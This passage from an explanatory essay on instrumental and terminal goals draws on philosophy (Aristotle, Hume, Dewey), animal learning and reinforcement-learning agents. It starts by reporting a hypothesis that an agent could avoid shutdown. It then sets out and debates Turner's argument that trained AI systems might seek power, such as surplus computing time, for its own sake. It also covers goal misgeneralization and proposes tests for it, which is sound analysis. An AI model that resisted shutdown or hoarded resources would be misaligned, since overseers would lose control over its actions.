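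Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could make an agent avoid shutdown even if people want it to shut down, though they don't report a case. Steps towards shutdown would have a high value because they lead to what people want, and a reward function learned from people's choices might reward each step. The agent could earn nothing more once it had shut down, so it might keep preparing to shut down without ever doing so. In the usual argument, by contrast, an agent avoids shutdown because it needs to keep working on some other goal.

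### Power sought for its own sake

A means that is useful in many tasks may be particularly likely to become an end. Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorem about keeping options open and posts online as turntrout, made this argument about power in 2024:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will generalise.
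3. Many tasks involve seeking power, for example by gaining money or computing resources.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power, so training will repeatedly reinforce its power-seeking.
5. There is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network will favour power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

He concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can. An early sign might be a system that regularly reserves slightly more computing time than it needs.

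The last step draws on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a person's values as influences on their decisions, strengthened by reward and activated by particular situations. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke. On this view, an AI could develop a tendency to gather resources without any plan that calls for them.

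The writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. A good agent keeps some savings and buys insurance even if it can't say exactly what it will need them for. He added that every agent must at some level stop asking why and act. For example, a muscle contracts when it receives a signal, and the movement still serves a purpose.

In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power Seeking*, another commenter passed on Turner's answer. Turner meant that the agent as a whole would seek power even when no larger plan required it, not that small parts of the network have desires of their own. A third reader thought this still sounded instrumental and compared it to a bias towards a strategy that has often worked.

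A version of the devaluation test could separate these views. Suppose an AI system knows that its project ends tonight and that nobody can use any leftover computing time after that. A system that reserves extra time as insurance should stop once the remaining work is safe. If it keeps reserving time, its behaviour no longer depends on the project. Turner's post predicts that systems will seek power in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan, but Gwern thinks this is already true of any agent with useful habits. The prediction therefore can't settle the dispute without such a test.

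It is also unclear whether training would reinforce the pursuit of power in general. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is a useful means to many goals, but finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. A system that often benefits from extra computing time might learn only to reserve computing time, just as the agents in the mazes learned to collect keys. Training can also discourage hoarding if the tasks penalize unused resources. Turner's argument plausibly explains how a bias could form, but gives little indication of how strong or general it would be.

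### How the process can be reversed

An animal gradually stops working for a cue if it keeps getting the cue without any reward, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction doesn't necessarily erase what the animal learned. In experiments where animals only react to a cue, an extinguished reaction can return when the animal meets the cue in a different place, or after some time. Rigoli notes that researchers have yet to study systematically whether the same is true of cues that animals work for. He also points out that people's ethical values mostly form in childhood and adolescence and change little afterwards.

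Money that never buys anything should slowly lose its cached value through extinction. If a miser's love of money doesn't fade, then having money either brings some reward of its own, such as a feeling of safety, or still serves another goal.

For artificial agents, adding the right situations to training can prevent the error. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ignored it, and more random levels helped further. But in a maze game where agents had to find cheese, they kept relying on its usual location until it could appear anywhere in quite a large region. Langosco and colleagues trained these agents on varied levels from the start, so the results don't show how easily an agent could unlearn a wrong goal.

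Later work looks for solutions that don't depend on the designer knowing which situations to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers situations that separate the true goal from a substitute and are very rare in training but common in use. It uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with too many keys, so a method that seeks high regret would concentrate on those mazes. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) accepts that unfamiliar situations will occur and investigates whether an agent can recognise them and ask an expert for help.

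Replanning can be faster than extinction or retraining, because the agent doesn't have to experience the means failing. Rescorla's animals may have replanned when they stopped reacting to the visual cue after the food lost its value. Their continued reaction to the tone suggests that replanning fails when an agent has a value for something but no record of what it leads to.

Replanning can't correct a mistaken reward. The agent in the three-state example already plans perfectly, so someone has to change its reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a score, adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher score, and subtracts reward when it moves to one with a lower score.

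Suppose the designer scores the three states 0, 97 and 99 and adds the change in score at each move to the true reward. Moving to the middle state then adds 97, moving on to the final state adds 2, and returning to the common state subtracts 99, so the extra rewards cancel out over a full round. An agent that stays in the middle state gets no further extra reward, only the true reward of −1 at each step, so it does better to move on. The scores don't have to be accurate, because the extra rewards cancel out whatever the scores are.

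## Whether every chain must end in something wanted for itself

The running example treats food as the terminal goal, but the person may want food in order to stop feeling hungry or to stay alive, and may want that for some further reason. Philosophers have argued since antiquity that such a chain must end in something the person wants for its own sake. Critics reply that people can revise any end point, or that goals don't divide neatly into terminal and derived ones.

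### The regress argument

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Exercise is two links from the terminal goal if that goal is freedom from pain, and four if it is pleasure.

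Some two thousand years earlier, Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, had argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would never end and their desire would be "empty and vain". One can set out the argument in six steps:

1. An agent wants at least one thing.
2. It wants each thing for its own sake, for the sake of something else, or both.
3. If it wants nothing for its own sake, every goal has a parent, and following the parents either goes on forever or leads back to an earlier goal.
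4. A chain that goes on forever gives the agent no reason to pursue anything in it.
5. A chain that leads back to itself gives it no reason either.
6. So if the agent has a reason to pursue anything, it wants something for its own sake.

Neither philosopher mentions circles in these passages, but the argument needs the fifth step to work.

Reeve, Aristotle's translator and commentator, explains that the Greek word for "empty" suggests an empty cup, so an empty desire is presumably one that nothing can satisfy. People can have such desires, but it is doubtful whether acting on them is rational. The argument is therefore more convincing about what agents have reason to pursue than about what they actually pursue.

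Hume also claims that people who didn't care about an end would be just as indifferent to the means. This is true of an agent that plans, but not of the rats that, after long training, kept pressing a lever for food that researchers had spoiled.

### Endless and circular chains

An agent with finite memory can have an endless chain of goals. Suppose a courier reinvests all their savings every year in order to have more to invest the next year. The courier follows one simple rule, but each year's money is a means to the next year's.

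The discounted rewards in this chain add up to 0, because it never brings a reward. But the equation linking each value to the next, V(s) = r + γV(s′), has other solutions. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the savings could be worth 9 this year because they will be worth 10 next year, and 10 next year because they will be worth 11.1 the year after. These values satisfy the equation at every step, but after 50 years the savings would have to be worth about 1,750, even though they had never bought anything. If value has any upper limit, the only consistent solution is 0, which supports the fourth step.

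Most everyday circles of goals disappear once the goals have dates. A courier eats dinner on Monday to be able to work on Tuesday, and works on Tuesday to pay for that day's dinner. If the courier also enjoys dinner or dislikes hunger, each meal is an end as well as a means.

In a true circle, the courier would want training only for money and money only for training. With the same discount factor, each would be worth 0.9 times as much as the other, and therefore 0.81 times as much as itself, which is possible only if both are worth 0.

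A circle can still drive behaviour in an agent that relies on cached values long after it stops bringing any reward. Suppose training and money each have a cached value of 10 from when money bought food, but all the shops have since closed. With a learning rate of 0.5, each still has just over half its value after the agent has gone round the circle ten times. After fifty rounds, each is worth about 0.35.

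### One end or several

Even if every chain ends in something wanted for itself, the chains need not all end in the same thing. Similarly, each boy in a class may love a girl without there being one girl whom all the boys love. Reeve uses this comparison to explain a mistake Aristotle apparently makes at the start of the Nicomachean Ethics, where he moves from the claim that every pursuit aims at some good to the claim that all things aim at the good.

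Reeve also suggests a defence based on Aristotle's ordering of crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves generalship, and generalship serves politics, which decides what crafts a city needs. If every craft falls under politics, all the chains could end in the goal of politics. But Reeve sees a gap here too, because something can limit what people pursue without being what they pursue it for. Other people's rights, for example, may limit how someone seeks happiness.

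Aristotle elsewhere allows for more than one end. He thinks people would choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue even if nothing came of them, but that they also choose them for the sake of happiness. In his view, only happiness is never a means to something else, while wealth is only a means. His question of whether people would still choose a thing if nothing came of it is much like the devaluation test. A goal such as honour can be at level 0 because people want it for itself, and also at level 1 because they want it for the sake of happiness.

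If an agent makes consistent trade-offs, it hardly matters whether we say it has one end or several. Suppose a courier has two ends, a dinner that gives a reward of 10 and a concert that gives 6. A courier whose only end was the total reward, which we might call happiness, would make the same choices.

### Dewey's revisable ends

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that ends are turning points within activity rather than fixed points outside it. For a sailor, reaching a port ends one activity and begins another. Similarly, people threw and shot before there were targets, liked some of the results, and then made targets so that shooting would be more interesting.

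A behavior can exist before the goal it later serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a newborn that cries when it is hungry, without any purpose. The baby finds that crying brings food, and only then begins to cry in order to be fed.

The usual objection to Dewey is the regress argument. If people judge everything by its consequences, they seem to need some final end by which to judge those consequences. He replied that people don't fully know what they want until they know what getting it would involve. The encyclopedia describes someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, the walker has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. Given these obstacles, the walker finds the lake less attractive than before.

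An agent with fixed ends would make the same decision. Suppose reaching the lake has a reward of 10, and there is a 30% chance of falling off the log, which has a reward of −50. The expected reward of trying to cross is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the agent turns back, even though reaching the lake still has a reward of 10.

A second example is harder to explain this way. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews and decides that style matters more this time. A planner could reach that decision because style is now a means to a job. But Dewey thought deliberation can also change what people like, so the man comes to care more about style.

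Dewey conceded that deliberation always stops at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that people can question that attachment on another occasion. His view is compatible with the regress argument, which only requires that deliberation stop somewhere each time. Inferring that it must stop at the same point on every occasion would repeat the mistake about the boys and the girls.

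Dewey also argued that ends are themselves means, but this partly depends on how he used the word "end". In a 1938 essay, reprinted in 1964, he distinguishes a person's idea of a house from the finished house. The idea helps the person decide what to do, so it is a means, but it doesn't follow that the house is also a means. A critic similarly argues that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for achieving it, and adds that people don't always value the means as much as the end. For example, someone can want a job but hate the training for it.

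*Dewey's Theory of Values*, by McDonald, notes that scholars have disagreed over whether Dewey believed in intrinsic value at all. Dewey's chapter *Educational Values* suggests that he did, in a limited sense. It describes a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating and earning money. Each activity has intrinsic value while the man is enjoying it. The activities become means only when they compete, because the man must then compare them by how much they contribute to some further end. That comparison seems unnecessary, since someone who has to choose between a symphony and a meal may simply want one more than the other.

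### Goals compared to genes

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a more radical proposal. He imagines classifying genes as terminal or instrumental in evolutionary terms. The genes for chlorophyll, which plants use to capture light, hardly ever change. Treating them as terminal, and all other genes as means of passing them on, correctly predicts that the other genes will evolve in ways that help pass them on.

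But no gene is really terminal in this sense. The chlorophyll genes came early, and later genes evolved to work with them. Evolution could in principle replace the chlorophyll genes, but it would be hard to find a replacement that didn't disrupt everything that depends on them.

Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. We can then describe a person's goals by which ones have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. For example, a courier who has moved close to the depot and made friends at work may find it harder to give up the job than a hobby they enjoy for its own sake.

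This explains why goals persist. It doesn't answer the regress argument, which is about why goals are worth pursuing, because a goal that is hard to replace may still be pointless.

One reader used spinach to defend the distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. Someone who eats spinach only because they believe it is healthy may stop if they change their mind, and they are making a mistake if the belief is false. Someone who likes the taste doesn't need that belief to want it. The two kinds of wanting can also conflict, as when a person likes chocolate but has a health reason to avoid it.

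The spinach example is the most useful reply because it describes a test, although it works better for agents that plan than for those that rely on cached values. Terminal goals can still change. For example, nausea can put someone off chocolate without changing any belief about what chocolate leads to.

Another reader pointed out that many people never come to love their jobs, while people often love something the first time they try it. Both facts count against the idea that all values begin as strategies for getting something else and later become wanted for themselves. But the reader thought this had happened in some cases, mostly in childhood, and the experiments on cues that outlast their reward also suggest that it can.

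A third reader preferred to compare goals to a firm. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of middle managers. The firm usually dismisses people who stop being useful, but some are hard to dismiss, and the staff as a whole can pressure the founders. Similarly, a person usually drops a subgoal that no longer helps, but some subgoals become nearly terminal.

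A terminal goal can also become a derived one, the reverse of what happens to a miser. The reader describes someone who has valued honesty for its own sake since childhood but takes a job that rewards lying. The person decides that honesty was only ever a means and begins to deceive people for what they see as the greater good.

Ngo contrasts his view with one he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later spends them on what it values. Such an agent, if it wanted paperclips, might collect galaxies for a very long time before making any. In Ngo's view, gathering resources also creates new and richer values. The same reader questioned whether this is a good thing, replying that a small research charity that grew into a huge corporation would also acquire new goals, such as profit and large bonuses, and that its founders would have good reason to prevent this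 if they could do so at no cost.

Another exchange was about whether an agent has to create new terminal goals at all. One reader argued that if the agent could do the work without a new goal, adding one can only harm its existing goals. The reply, apparently from Ngo, was that every new goal becomes terminal to some degree, just as every new employee has some influence on a company's culture. He gave no argument for this premise there. The General Problem Solver, by contrast, created many subgoals and dropped each one when it had served its purpose.

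Others objected to the comparison with evolution. One argued that a gene has something like an end of its own, because it can spread even at the expense of other genes in the same organism, whereas evolution as a whole is not directed at spreading any particular gene. Another doubted that terminal goals are generally more stable than instrumental ones, because competition pushes very different agents towards the same means, such as money, while their terminal goals can vary more freely.

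### What brains may build in

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, once claimed that brains have no deeply built-in distinction between instrumental and final preferences. He argued that if a thought seems good, the brain processes it the same way whether it is good as a means or as an end. He withdrew the claim in January 2026 and wrote that everything in the passage had been wrong, confused or redundant.

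Elsewhere in his account, he does propose a related distinction between two parts of the brain. One has innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and avoiding pain, and the other learns about the world and comes up with thoughts and plans. Learned predictors connect the two by estimating how far each thought will satisfy the drives. A way of thinking might seem good because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with correcting programs, and so on through ten more links to an innate drive.

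A person doesn't necessarily want what is at the end of that chain. Byrnes argues that people can only want things they have a concept of, so a drive has to become attached to a concept before it can produce a goal. He expects that cocaine would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it because he never has. Conversely, someone may love football for its own sake even though an innate drive originally made it enjoyable.

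"Terminal" can mean either the source of the reward or the point where a person's reasons stop. Hunger may be the source of a courier's interest in food, while the courier's own reasons stop at enjoying dinner with friends. People who disagree about whether a goal is terminal may be using the word in different senses.

### Managed and unmanaged goals

Another writer replied to Ngo by proposing to speak of managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose a person wants caffeine and decides to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. The person should be able to switch to tea. If the part of the mind that was trying to get coffee acted as an independent agent, it might keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop. The writer suggests that minds have developed ways of controlling such parts:

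- A managed goal operates within a limited area. The process above it can change the goal without its consent, block it from considering some options, and weaken it if it causes trouble.
- An unmanaged goal has no such restrictions and can resist pressure to change.

Most goals would fall between the two extremes, with many close to one or the other. The writer adds that close management blocks many useful thoughts along with a few harmful ones. The alternative is to trust a part of the mind that already values cooperation. The writer bases this on personal observation, not experiments.

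The proposal fits some systems better than others. In the General Problem Solver, a subgoal was only an entry in a record, so it could not resist anything. In Kulkarni and colleagues' two-level agent, the lower policy earned its own reward for reaching each goal, so it mattered that the higher policy controlled which goal the lower one pursued.

These terms also do not replace "terminal" and "derived", because they describe who controls a goal, not what it is for. A courier who loves chess for its own sake but limits play to Sundays has a terminal goal that is also managed. A miser's saving may have begun as a derived goal and later escaped management.

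### Disputes over words and over behaviour

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation. In others, the competing views predict different behaviour, so experiments could help settle them.

| Dispute | Different behaviour? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one terminal goal, or several that add up? | No, if trade-offs are consistent | A decision about how to count |
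| Is a person's idea of an end also a means? | No | Agreement on the word "end" |
| Can deliberation change what people like? | Yes | Whether the man still prefers stylish clothes when nobody will see them |
| Do people want spinach for itself? | Yes | Whether they still eat it after learning that it isn't healthy |
| Are early goals terminal, or only hard to replace? | Yes | Whether they fade faster when nothing else depends on them |

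Ngo's view is the hardest to test with people, because researchers can't control which values a child develops first. They could test it with artificial agents by first rewarding two groups for collecting keys. One group would then learn many skills that use keys, while the other learned equally rewarding skills that don't. Finally, they would stop all rewards for keys and for anything that keys make possible, and measure how long each group kept collecting keys.

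If dependence makes early goals hard to replace, the agents with many key-based skills should take longer to stop, whereas both groups should stop at about the same time if only the original reward matters. Before removing the rewards, the researchers would also have to make sure that keys had the same cached value in both groups. Otherwise the first group might persist only because keys had led to more rewards in the past.
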